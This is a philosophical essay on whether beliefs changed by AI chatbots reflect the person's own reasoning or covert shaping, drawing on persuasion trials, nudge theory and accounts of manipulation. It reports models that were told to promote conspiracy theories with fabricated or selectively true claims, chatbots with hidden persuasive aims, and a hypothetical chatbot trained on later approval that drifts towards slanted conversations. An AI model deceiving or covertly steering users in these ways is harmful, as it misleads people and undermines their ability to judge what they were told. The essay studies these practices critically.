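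In the fourth of these experiments, Costello and colleagues also gave the corrective conversation to people whom a model had argued out of a theory, and their doubts persisted. So reconsideration can separate well-supported beliefs from poorly supported ones. But these participants had a lot of help, because the correcting model had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. Anna, reading on her own, might never discover which of the chatbot's claims were wrong.

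Attitudes to policies are a mixed case because they are partly desires, and critics doubt that transparency extends to desires. Someone could support harsher prison sentences and wish she were more forgiving. But the attitude scores in persuasion trials seem to behave much like beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr averaged three items, on whether people supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Across the whole trial, support rose by 11.4 points and expectations of good consequences rose by 9.0, so on average people expected better results from the policy as well as favouring it more.

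### The circularity objection

Approval of the process looks more promising, because Anna can withhold it while keeping the belief. The difficulty is that the person who now judges the conversation is partly a product of it:

1. When people judge an influence afterwards, they use the standards and information they have by then.
2. The influence may have changed some of those standards and some of that information.
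3. Their approval may therefore be one of its effects.
4. If the influence would have produced approval whether people reasoned or were merely steered, their approval doesn't show which of these happened.

So later approval can't by itself establish that a change was the person's own doing.

Suppose Ben is as much like Anna as two people can be and also starts at 50, but a coin toss assigns him a chatbot that argues for a second gunman, and he ends at 80. Ten months later, both still hold their new beliefs, and both read the instructions their chatbot was following. Anna is glad of the conversation because she thinks it cleared up a muddle that had bothered her for years. Ben is glad of his because he thinks it told him what the official account leaves out. The coin toss decided which belief each of them was pleased to have, and at most one of them is right about Kennedy, so a person's approval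 of a change of belief doesn't show that the change was sound.

Both may still have thought carefully, or a fluent chatbot could have persuaded them of anything. Their approval doesn't help us decide between these explanations.

Costello and colleagues' experiments, which moved similar people's beliefs in opposite directions, come close to the first half of this test. In the first experiment, participants rated the two models as almost equally biased, at 0.14 for the promoting model and 0.19 for the debunking one on a scale from −2 to 2. We can only guess whether both groups would have approved ten months later, because the researchers corrected the false beliefs before anyone left.

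#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a conversation usually influences only what someone believes about its topic. Ten minutes of talking with a chatbot about the Kennedy assassination may change what Anna believes about rifles and witnesses without changing her arithmetic, her views on lying or her dislike of being tricked. If she later learns that the chatbot invented a witness, she can still condemn it. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked for much the same reason. The misleading model had changed what people believed about one theory, but they still cared whether the evidence for it was real.

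This weakens the second premise considerably for a short chat about a narrow subject. But a conversation may also change the standards people use to judge it. People's trust in AI rose by about half a point on a 7-point scale after the misleading conversations, and how much people trust a source affects whether they think it treated them fairly. Conversations about morality can have a broader effect. Two weeks after the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people still leaned towards the utilitarian or deontological principles that their chatbot had argued for. If we asked them whether a chatbot may covertly steer people for a good cause, a utilitarian would look at the results, while a deontologist might object to the steering itself. The conversation they are judging may therefore have determined their answer.

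Another reply is that everyone gets their standards from parents, teachers, books and friends. If acquired standards made a judgment worthless, a chemist's approval of her training would be worthless, since she judges it with what it taught her. Anna's earlier self wasn't a neutral judge either, because her old standards also had causes, and she knew less about the assassination then.

I think a sweeping version of the objection fails for this reason, but a narrower one survives. The chemist can run experiments whose results don't depend on what her teachers told her, and Anna can likewise check some of the chatbot's claims. But if most of what she knows about the other side came from the chatbot, she will find it much harder to tell whether the conversation treated that side fairly. So her approval counts for something, but less the more it relies on what the chatbot supplied. Disapproval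 is often more informative. If an influence tends to make people approve of it, someone who objects does so despite that tendency, unless she disliked chatbots to begin with.

### "As judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers have had a similar argument about nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) defends this criterion by distinguishing between types of cases.

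Some cases are easy to judge. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after the government requires graphic health images on cigarette packets. He wanted help beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. In Frankfurt's terms, the images strengthened the desire that Ted already wanted to act on. Someone who asked a chatbot to talk her out of a belief she suspected was silly would be in Ted's position. Participants in persuasion trials usually aren't, because they agree to have a conversation, not to give up a particular belief.

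Jonathan's case is harder. He liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings stopped him, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of the warnings, but he is judging them by preferences they gave him. Thomas's case is harder still. He is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses what he stands to lose without it, Thomas agrees. If the doctor advises against it and stresses what he stands to lose by having it, Thomas agrees with that instead. He is content either way, so both pieces of advice meet the criterion.

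The economist Robert Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their criterion. In cases like Thomas's, he takes it to mean the preferences people already have underneath their biases, and he doubts such preferences exist. Sunstein instead uses the preferences people have after the nudge. Sugden's reply, quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, is that by that standard any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off as judged by himself.

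Sunstein largely accepts that the criterion can't be used to choose between Thomas's two worlds, but he thinks it still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria puts the salads in front and a customer takes one and doesn't like it, the nudge has failed. To choose among the nudges that pass, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when nobody steers them. He also admits some unease about nudges that alter preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

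The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider the most extreme cases, transformative experiences, in *As Judged by Themselves*. They argue that the criterion is indeterminate for these experiences because people might be happy with their choice either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes things like their core preferences and life goals. Someone who falls in love for the first time, for example, may judge the result by priorities she didn't have before, and neither her old priorities nor her new ones are obviously the right standard.

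A chat about Kennedy doesn't transform anyone in this sense, so Anna is more like Thomas, whom someone steered when he had no firm view. But there is a fact about how many gunmen there were, whereas there may be none about which of Thomas's two lives is better. We can therefore judge changed beliefs partly by their accuracy, as Sunstein wants to judge choices by welfare, and this lets us distinguish Anna's case from Ben's. Accuracy doesn't show whether Anna reasoned her way to the truth or ended up there because the coin gave her the chatbot arguing for it.

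The problem would become worse if developers trained a chatbot to win later approval. Suppose a company asks users a month after each conversation whether they are glad they had it, and trains the chatbot to do more of whatever led to a yes. Their answers depend on how good the conversation was, but also on the standards and information they have a month later. Training can therefore raise approval by improving the conversations or by changing the users, for example by leaving them more trusting of the chatbot, less aware of the counterarguments or fonder of their new opinion. If 70 per cent of users approve of straightforward conversations and 80 per cent approve of slightly slanted ones, training will favour the slanted ones, even if nobody intends this and the model has no plan to win people over.

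### What experiments have asked

No trial of AI persuasion seems to have asked people whom a chatbot had persuaded whether, now that they knew how it had changed their minds, they approved. Researchers have asked several questions that come near one of the four ways in which Anna might stand by her belief:

| Question | Trial | When | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you rate the same policy now? | Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months (median) | Still holding the belief |
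| Would you argue with people who believe the theory? | GPT-4 experiments | Minutes after | Defending it |
| What would you post about the theory? | Costello and colleagues | Minutes after | Defending it |
| How do you rate the theory after a correction? | Costello and colleagues | Same session | Affirming it on reconsideration |
| Is this an acceptable way to campaign? | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Minutes after | Approving of the process |

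Willingness to speak up is a poor measure of whether people stand by a belief. Debunking made people less willing to share posts in favour of their theory even when it hadn't lowered their belief in it. Changes in belief and changes in what people would share were only moderately correlated (0.34 after debunking and 0.41 after promotion). People may keep quiet about a theory they still believe, for instance because they have just learned how easily others could rebut it.

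Ratings of trust, learning and convincingness are even less direct measures of endorsement. Costello and colleagues asked whether people "generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT", which is a question about AI in general rather than the conversation they had just had. They and other researchers also asked people how strong or convincing the chatbot's arguments were and how much they had learned, but someone can find a conversation informative and convincing and still wish they hadn't had it.

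In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues measured how much people still believed the theory once they knew that the AI might have misled them. They did not measure whether people approved of what had happened, which would have taken one more question.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came nearest to testing this. They told participants that the chatbot represented a campaign for the policy, and afterwards asked whether this approach was acceptable, whether it felt manipulative and whether campaigns should operate like this. For people who began neutral, their model estimates acceptability at 4.85 out of 7 without any disclosure and about 4.46 if they had read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, which is still above the midpoint of 4. Among people who had read the instructions, average agreement that they felt deceived was 2.0 out of 7, compared with 1.8 among people who saw no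 disclosure. About a fifth of those who had read the instructions didn't remember the disclosure correctly, but a separate estimate for those it did reach gives only a slightly larger drop in acceptability, 0.44 points.

So people who knew the chatbot's instructions were, on average, mildly tolerant of what it was doing, which is less than approving of having been changed. They judged a campaign's methods rather than its effect on them. Sunstein grants a similar point about surveys in which strong majorities approve of health nudges, since people can favour nudges in general without wanting to be nudged themselves. The average also mixes people who had changed their minds with people who hadn't. Those who read the instructions did so before the chat, so they could be on their guard. The other 1,003 participants learned about the instructions only in the debriefing, after they had given their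 ratings.

The same data contain a hint that the circularity objection is more than a philosopher's worry. People who already supported the policy found the campaign's methods more acceptable. A starting attitude 50 points higher went with a rating 0.72 points higher, nearly twice the difference that reading the instructions made. If support that a chatbot creates works like support that people bring with them, the 12.6-point shift in the group without a disclosure would have raised acceptability by

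0.72 × 12.6 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.18 points

This is a small amount, and a correlation across people can't show that agreeing with a policy makes anyone more tolerant of the methods used to argue for it. Supporters may have found less to object to in the conversation. But if people do judge a method partly by whether they like its conclusion, a chatbot that changes their minds will also gain some approval for how it did so.

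## What separates a person's own reflection from successful shaping

Ten months after her conversation about the Kennedy assassination, Anna still thinks that Oswald acted alone, and she is glad that the chatbot changed her mind. Neither fact shows whether she reasoned her way to the belief or the chatbot steered her to it. The difference might lie in the history of the belief, how Anna responded to reasons, how the chatbot behaved, or whether the chatbot's success depended on the truth. Philosophers have mostly developed these ideas for values and choices, so they need some adjustment to apply to a factual belief like Anna's.

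### How the belief came about

The philosopher John Christman's theory of autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to govern her own life, includes a test based on an attitude's history. Suppose Anna learns exactly how she came to have an attitude, then reflects on it at length, under different conditions and without distortion. If she would then feel alienated from the attitude, meaning that she couldn't accept it as part of her own life story, the attitude isn't autonomous.

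The test is hypothetical, so Anna doesn't have to go through any of this. Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that the autonomy liberal politics relies on doesn't demand more self-knowledge or reflection than citizens can manage or would want. He also doesn't require people to be able to give up their commitments. According to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers this unrealistic because some commitments define people completely.

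A thought experiment published by Alfred Mele in 1995 shows why it might matter how a person came to hold her values. A dean wants Beth, an easygoing philosopher, to work as hard as her most driven colleague. He hires brainwashers, who give Beth the colleague's values without her knowledge. The two philosophers now care about the same things, and each is happy with her priorities. But the colleague developed her values over years, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. Mele concludes that only the colleague is autonomous in her devotion to work. Because the two are now alike, this difference in autonomy must come from how they acquired their values.

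Beth is also a hard case for Christman. When she learns about the brainwashers, she may be delighted, because she now judges everything by how much work it helps her do. Christman can reply that the brainwashing distorts her reflection, so her approval doesn't count. But then we need a way to recognise distortion that doesn't rely on Beth's own verdict, which is the circularity problem again.

Mele's brainwashers bypass a person's capacities more thoroughly than a conversation does. Participants in the conspiracy trials read the arguments and typed replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration wouldn't count as manipulation if manipulation had to bypass reason as completely as hypnosis supposedly does. Mele's case is therefore clearly not one of reflection, but we can't use it to judge Anna's.

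How a person came to hold a belief matters mainly as evidence of whether they have good reason to hold it. Suppose Anna finds out that the chatbot was instructed to lower her rating whatever she said. She may resent this, but if she has confirmed that the witnesses it cited were real, she has as much reason as before to think Oswald acted alone. If the chatbot invented the witnesses, she has lost those reasons, whether or not she feels alienated from the belief.

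Experiments that end with a debriefing come close to carrying out Christman's test. In the conspiracy-promotion experiments, people who learned that the model might have misled them became less confident than they had been at the start. But they also heard a rebuttal of its false claims, so we don't know what effect learning this would have had by itself. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots with hidden incentives had conversations with participants that resembled everyday use. At the end, the researchers told participants what the incentive had been, which is the kind of information Christman's test requires.

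### Whether worse arguments would have failed

Anna responded to reasons if a chatbot with worse arguments would have left her at 50. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 20 degrees is evidence of the temperature only if the reading would have been different in a colder room. This criterion is attractive because it depends on what changed her belief, not on how she feels about it or what the persuader wanted. She can meet it without remembering the arguments.

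A chatbot with a backup plan is a problem for this test. Suppose the chatbot would have flattered Anna for two hours until she gave in if she had rejected the evidence. She finds the evidence convincing, so it never flatters her. She would have ended at 20 even with worse arguments, yet she reasoned her way there. Frankfurt used cases like this in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza later dealt with them by judging only the process that actually produced the action and ignoring what a backup would have done. For Anna, this means checking whether she would still have changed her mind if she had weighed worse evidence in the same way.

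One version of the debunking dialogue in *Just the Facts* comes near to this. Costello and colleagues forbade the model to use evidence or reasoning, so it told stories and appealed to feelings instead. In 91 per cent of its first messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. On average, these conversations contained fewer than one specific empirical claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 3.8 points, against 10.9 in the standard version. Some of this is probably drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the control group of the researchers' second experiment. If we subtract the drift from both figures, the share of the change that didn't need evidence is

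(3.8 − 1.4) ÷ (10.9 − 1.4) ≈ 25 per cent

So most of the change depended on people getting reasons, though not necessarily good ones.

It also isn't obvious what "worse" should mean. Anna can catch a contradiction by reading carefully, but not a fabricated witness, and her thinking may be faultless even if she believes the witness is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo, who both describe manipulation as interfering with people's response to reasons. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and it is unclear which ones a manipulator has to interfere with. Whether Anna counts as manipulated on such a view depends on the answer, because she responds well to the reasons as they appear to her, but not to the facts behind them.

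We could say that reflection requires only responding well to what seem to be good reasons. That seems fair to people who think hard but believe a lie, but it also means that a skilled liar can produce reflection in other people at will.

### How the persuader behaved

Perhaps we should look at the persuader instead. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. In their example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends parade the finest martinis in front of you, and you give in. Other friends know that you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends who shared the articles manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink.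 You knew what the friends with the martinis were doing and could take it into account, but you didn't know that the other friends were using the articles to influence you.

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if the persuader hides it on purpose, but the target needn't understand every detail for it to count as open. Smokers can work out why a cigarette packet carries a graphic warning without knowing the psychology of disgust. But if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues accept that someone can be manipulated and still decide rationally, because their test is whether people are aware of the influence.

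Most people would also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, although the target almost always notices them. Susser and colleagues reply that if someone knows he is being guilt-tripped and can't resist, he is being coerced, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has been persuaded by bad reasons. This keeps the definition consistent, but few parents who give in to a nagging teenager would say they had been either coerced or persuaded.

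Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) focuses more on what the persuader tries to bring about. Noggle holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, beliefs should be true, and we should pay attention to the relevant ones. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals. Lying is the most obvious way to do this, but Iago manipulates Othello largely through insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief. Deliberately leaving out relevant facts also counts, as does distracting someone from what matters with a flood of irrelevant information. Temptation is also manipulative for Noggle, because it gives people desires that conflict with what they think they have most reason to do. He would therefore call the friends with the martinis manipulative, but not the friends with the articles, provided they thought the information true and relevant. Susser and colleagues reach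 the opposite verdict.

Neither theory makes it manipulative to want a particular conclusion, as teachers and advocates do. A chemistry teacher plans for the whole class to conclude that water contains hydrogen, and a defence lawyer may want an acquittal before she has read the file. The teacher says openly what she is teaching and uses arguments she believes. The lawyer is a harder case, because she may use arguments that don't convince her. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, would exclude such arguments from ideal democratic persuasion. Still, the jury knows whose side she is on and also hears from the prosecution. Unlike the lawyer, a chatbot in a persuasion trial usually has no opponent, so participants hear only its side.

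Both theories depend on what the persuader intends or believes, which makes them hard to apply to a language model. We can look to the people who wrote its instructions, but they may never have seen the arguments it produced. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, requires less intent. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without regard for whether their method reveals reasons to those people. A company that trained a chatbot solely on how far it moved people's ratings would fit this description, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

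Whichever theory is right, the persuader's conduct doesn't determine how the listener reasons. Anna might skim an honest chatbot's messages and give in because they are long. Or she might read an article that scheming friends arranged for her to find, check the figures and reason correctly.

### Whether success depends on the truth

Suppose that a chatbot persuades 40 per cent of the people it talks to, whether its claim is true or false. Anna talks to it about a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and it persuades her. If that is all we know, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the claim is true:

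P(true | persuaded) = P(true) × P(persuaded | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(persuaded | true) + P(false) × P(persuaded | false)]

= (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 50 per cent

The probability hasn't moved, so the fact that the chatbot persuaded her is no evidence for the claim. Now suppose that it still persuades 40 per cent of people when the claim is true, but only 10 per cent when it is false:

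(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 per cent

In 100 conversations, half of them about true claims, this chatbot persuades 20 people of something true and 5 of something false, so Anna's new belief is probably true.

The 80 per cent figure depends on starting with even odds. In the promotion experiments, an automated fact-check by Costello and colleagues rated only 2 per cent of the participants' conspiracy theories true. If a chatbot argued for theories like these and persuaded people at the same rates, 40 per cent for true theories and 10 per cent for false ones, a theory that someone came to believe would have only an 8 per cent chance of being true.

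All this concerns only the fact that someone changed her mind. Evidence that she can check counts separately. In one of the debunking dialogues, for example, the model explained that the American flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge, which is why it stands out without wind. Anyone can look for the rod in the photographs, and what they see is good evidence even if the chatbot could have argued just as successfully that the landings were fake.

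Anna does need to consider how the chatbot chose its evidence. Suppose that it can find five true but suspicious-looking facts in support of every true theory and of 90 per cent of false ones. It gives Anna five such facts, and she checks them and finds no mistakes. If she started out thinking the theory was as likely to be true as false, the probability that it is true rises only to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53 per cent, because the chatbot would very likely have found five such facts even if the theory were false. Using true statements to mislead is called paltering, and Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o did it when they told it to promote conspiracy theories truthfully.

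In the first experiment, the model moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them, so an ordinary change of belief was little evidence of which side was true. Changes of at least 40 points were better evidence, since debunking produced them in 16 per cent of people and promotion in 7 per cent. Nearly all the theories were false, so we can treat debunking as the true side. If the model was equally likely to argue either side, a change of at least 40 points makes it about 70 per cent likely that it was arguing for the truth, since 16 ÷ (16 + 7) ≈ 0.70. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, which suggests that trust made them easier to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

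A person can meet this criterion even if only the persuader is sensitive to the truth. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, so someone who believed whatever it said about them would meet the criterion fairly well, but only because the model's arguments depended on the truth. A defender can reply that everyone relies on testimony, and that trusting a source with a good record is reasonable. That is true, and if he trusts the model because he knows its record, he has done some thinking of his own. If he would have trusted any fluent chatbot, his beliefs depend on the truth only because he happened to use this one.

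### Three chatbots compared

We can test the criteria on a debunker that uses accurate facts, a model that misleads people, and a chatbot with a hidden moral aim.

The debunker seems the most innocent of the three, but participants didn't necessarily know that it had been instructed to persuade them to stop believing their theory. They did know that it was an AI, and a fact-checker found almost nothing wrong with a sample of its claims. In the standard version of *Just the Facts*, however, participants were told that the purpose of the dialogue was to see how humans and AI "can engage around complicated topics", and were asked to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". According to Costello and colleagues, participants in the original GPT-4 experiments were also told that the AI was neutral.

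This counts as at least partly hidden influence under Susser and colleagues' definition. People would soon have noticed that the AI was arguing against their theory, but they had been told to think of it as neutral and could easily have taken its arguments for an impartial summary. Alan Strudler, another philosopher in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, describes a narrower kind of manipulation, which works only because the target is unaware of how it works. The debunker doesn't seem to fit that description, because its effect was not detectably smaller when the researchers announced that the AI would try to change people's minds. However, the introduction containing that announcement went on to call the AI neutral, so this was not a very clean test of openness.

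The chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues always argued towards the middle of the nine-point scale, and picked a side at random if someone's rating was already there. Two people who rated the same act of nepotism at 4 and 6 would therefore have heard opposite arguments, regardless of the act's merits. In a pilot survey, the eight acts had average ratings just below 5, so the chatbot was pushing people towards the average opinion. Someone who thinks the majority is usually right about nepotism could argue that the chatbot improved participants' judgment by accident.

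| | Debunker with accurate facts | Misleading model | Chatbot with a hidden moral aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would people disown the change on learning its history? | Probably not | Yes, at least after a rebuttal | Unknown |
| Would worse arguments have failed? | Mostly, if "worse" means no evidence | Not if the fabrications looked good | Untested |
| Was the influence hidden? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
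| Did the persuader try to induce faulty thinking? | No, apart from the "neutral" label | Yes | Depends on its arguments |
| Did success depend on the truth? | Probably to some extent | Hardly | Its aim ignored the merits |

The misleading model's influence does badly on almost every criterion. The only point in its favor is that people may have reasoned well from the false evidence the model generated.

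Opinions will differ more about the debunker. Its main fault is its lack of openness. Someone who cares about history or truth might consider this minor, but Susser and colleagues would not. One honest sentence in the introduction, without the word "neutral", would remove most of the fault. Its record on truth is also weaker than it looks, because its instructions were to argue against real conspiracies too, although it had less effect on belief in the more plausible theories.

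The choice of criterion matters a great deal for the moral chatbot. By Susser and colleagues' definition, it manipulated people because its aim was secret. By Noggle's, the answer depends on whether it used arguments that it, or its designer, considered bad. If the arguments were good and people weighed them, they were responding to reasons. Sensitivity to truth is hard to apply because people disagree about whether moral judgments can be true, and those who think so have no agreed way to check. For example, people can't look up how immoral it is to tell your wife loudly that her cooking tastes awful, which was another of the eight acts.

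### Whether a change can be both

Strictly defined, reflection and shaping exclude each other, because only in reflection would worse reasons have led to a different result. But the other halves of their definitions are compatible, since a change can come from the person's own assessment of reasons and also follow the persuader's aim, as it does whenever a good teacher succeeds. How, then, should we classify a change that a persuader intends and achieves by offering good reasons, which the listener weighs well?

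One answer is that this is simply reflection. The persuader's aim explains why Anna came across the arguments, but not why she accepted them. We come across most arguments because somebody wanted us to. Some evidence also suggests that the aim can be unimportant. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 11.6 points when the model was told only to inform people, compared with 10.9 when it was told to persuade them. The trial could have missed a difference of a few points, but if people change their minds about equally with or without instructions to the model to persuade them, those instructions can't explain most of the change.

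The best argument on the other side is that the persuader chooses which reasons people see. Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, compares a manipulator to the driver of a car, which moves by its own engine but goes where the driver steers it. Anna may likewise reason well and still end up where the chatbot steers her. In the promotion experiment where Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be truthful, confidence in a theory fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against it and rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for it. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, and most of what both groups heard was accurate, yet the side the model argued made a difference of nearly 16 points. Without the instruction to be truthful, the difference was about 25 points, so requiring accuracy removed only a little over a third of it. The effect of the model's assigned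 side may have been even larger, because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory.

Both answers can be right about the same conversation. If the chatbot had the same aim but worse arguments, Anna might stay at 50. If it had the opposite aim and equally good arguments, she might end at 65 instead of 20. In that case, her belief depends on both the quality of the reasons and who selected them, and each dependence can be strong or weak. Calling the change only reflection or only shaping would leave out part of what caused it.

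The chatbot's choice of arguments matters less if the ones it left out would have made no difference. If Anna would still have ended at 20 after also hearing the best case for a second gunman, the chatbot may have produced the intended change, but it didn't need to omit that case to do so.

### When there are too many claims to weigh

People have very little time to weigh the reasons a chatbot gives them. Simon reports that the models that put the most facts in their answers were the most persuasive, which is hard to reconcile with his view that persuasion lets people inspect the reasons. In a standard debunking conversation in *Just the Facts*, the model wrote 1,226 words on average and made 26 claims. Reading that much takes about five minutes at 240 words a minute. If the conversation lasts eight minutes, the average for the original GPT-4 dialogues, that leaves three minutes for typing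 replies and thinking, or at most seven seconds per claim.

Enough arguments can persuade even someone with good judgment of a false claim. Suppose that Anna finds 40 per cent of arguments for true claims convincing, but only 10 per cent of arguments for false ones. If she judges each argument independently and a single convincing one changes her mind, the chance that *n* arguments persuade her is 1 − 0.6ⁿ for a true claim and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for a false one.

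| Number of arguments | Persuaded if the claim is true | Persuaded if it is false | Chance that the claim is true, given even odds and that she was persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% | 69% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

With 20 arguments, the chatbot can persuade Anna of almost anything, even though she judges each argument as well as she did before. She would sincerely say she had thought it over, but she would nearly always reach the conclusion the chatbot argued for.

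The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a sensible listener also takes the failed arguments into account. If Anna rejects 19 arguments and accepts one, she ought to wonder why the chatbot needed so many. People who are reading quickly may not do this, since they may not notice that an argument has failed.

The evidence from debunking is fairly reassuring about the worry that AI changes beliefs through sheer volume. Shorter replies worked about as well, and in Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single tailored message that some participants received with no chance to reply had 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect. The AI therefore doesn't depend on wearing people down over several rounds. Repeated exchanges may matter more in politics, since conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than single messages in the large British study that Simon describes.

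Noggle objected specifically to irrelevant information, and the debunking dialogues also contained some. When the researchers had a model classify the claims from their first experiment, about a quarter fell into a group that does little to settle whether a theory is true, such as the claim that Kennedy and Oswald were both taken to Parkland Hospital. But nearly half were specific empirical claims, which a reader could look up.

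Anna doesn't have to check every claim. She could save the conversation and check three at random the next day. When Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories, 41 per cent of its claims were false. With a model like that, she would find at least one false claim about four times in five (1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79). If the chatbot had used only selected true facts, she would find nothing wrong and would have to read what the other side says.

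## Follow-up measures that could tell reflection from shaping

If Anna looks up the chatbot's claims, reads the other side, and then changes her rating, nobody can be sure why. But researchers who recontact thousands of participants can pick half of them at random, give that half something new, such as the chatbot's instructions, and compare the two halves' ratings. This only helps if people who reasoned their way to a belief would respond differently from people whom the chatbot steered, and in some natural-looking tests they would not.

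### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

The simplest test is to tell half the participants what the chatbot's aim was and then ask for their rating again. The new ratings would not reliably distinguish reasoned beliefs from shaped ones, because learning the aim could weaken a reasoned belief or leave a shaped one unchanged.

Beliefs can persist after the evidence for them is discredited. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), people received false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then revealed that they had assigned the feedback at random beforehand. Participants still judged their own ability partly by the feedback, and observers who had watched the task and the debriefing judged the participants the same way. Participants' mistaken views of their own ability generally disappeared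 only when the researchers also explained how impressions outlast discredited evidence.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, led people towards opposite conclusions, as some AI trials do. Students read about one successful and one failed firefighter, and the two cases suggested either that good firefighters take more risks or that they take fewer. Some students wrote an explanation of why this might be so. The researchers then told most of the students that both firefighters were fictitious. Finally, the students predicted how much more often good firefighters than bad ones would choose the risky option on new questions. The gap between the two versions shows how much influence the invented cases still had:

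| | Cases suggest more risk | Cases suggest less risk | Gap | Share of the full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not debriefed | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 | 100% |
| Debriefed | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 | 45% |
| Wrote an explanation, then debriefed | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 | 84% |

Each average comes from only ten students, so the percentages are rough. But the last row counts against treating a belief's survival as a sign of good reasoning, because the students who had thought more about the relationship kept more of a belief that no longer had any evidence behind it. Anderson and colleagues point out that this isn't always unreasonable, since a fictitious case can draw attention to a real cause. For example, a student might realise that some rescues take nerve. Still, the two groups held opposite views because they had received different booklets, so at least one group was wrong.

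Other debriefings have worked much better. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 52 per cent of participants believed in an event that had never happened. After the debriefing, 6.8 per cent still did, and three days later 8 per cent did. *Debriefing works* reports that belief in fake news stories had declined a week after a detailed debriefing, although some people still "remembered" the stories.

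The difference may lie in what people learned. Participants in the memory and fake-news studies learned at debriefing that something was false, while those in the firefighter study learned only that their evidence was worthless, which left the question itself open. Learning about a chatbot's instructions leaves even more open, because a chatbot told to argue one side may have used only true facts. If Anna has weighed those facts well, learning about the instructions should make her wonder what the chatbot left out, but it shouldn't move her back to 50.

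#### Labels and warnings

Several experiments have tested whether knowing that a text comes from an AI changes how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. At random, a third were told that an expert AI model had written the message, a third were told that a human policy expert had written it, and a third saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the label believed it. The effect was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance.

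This result is compatible with both reflection and shaping. A label doesn't show the writer's aim or the quality of the arguments, so people who weigh the arguments have little reason to react to it, and people who don't may ignore it too. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. Such ratings can't replace a measurement of belief, because people can be moved by a message without thinking well of it.

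Telling people that a chatbot aims to persuade them can reduce its effect more than telling them it is an AI. In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, attitudes shifted by about 13 points even when people were told the chatbot was an AI, but telling them about its persuasive aim and instructions halved the shift. People told about the aim also reported arguing back more in their heads, by 0.49 points on a 7-point scale, which suggests that they scrutinised the case more closely. But they also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, so some may simply have disliked it, and either response could explain the smaller shift. Because they learned of the aim before the conversation, the result shows how people resist persuasion rather than how they revise a belief they already hold.

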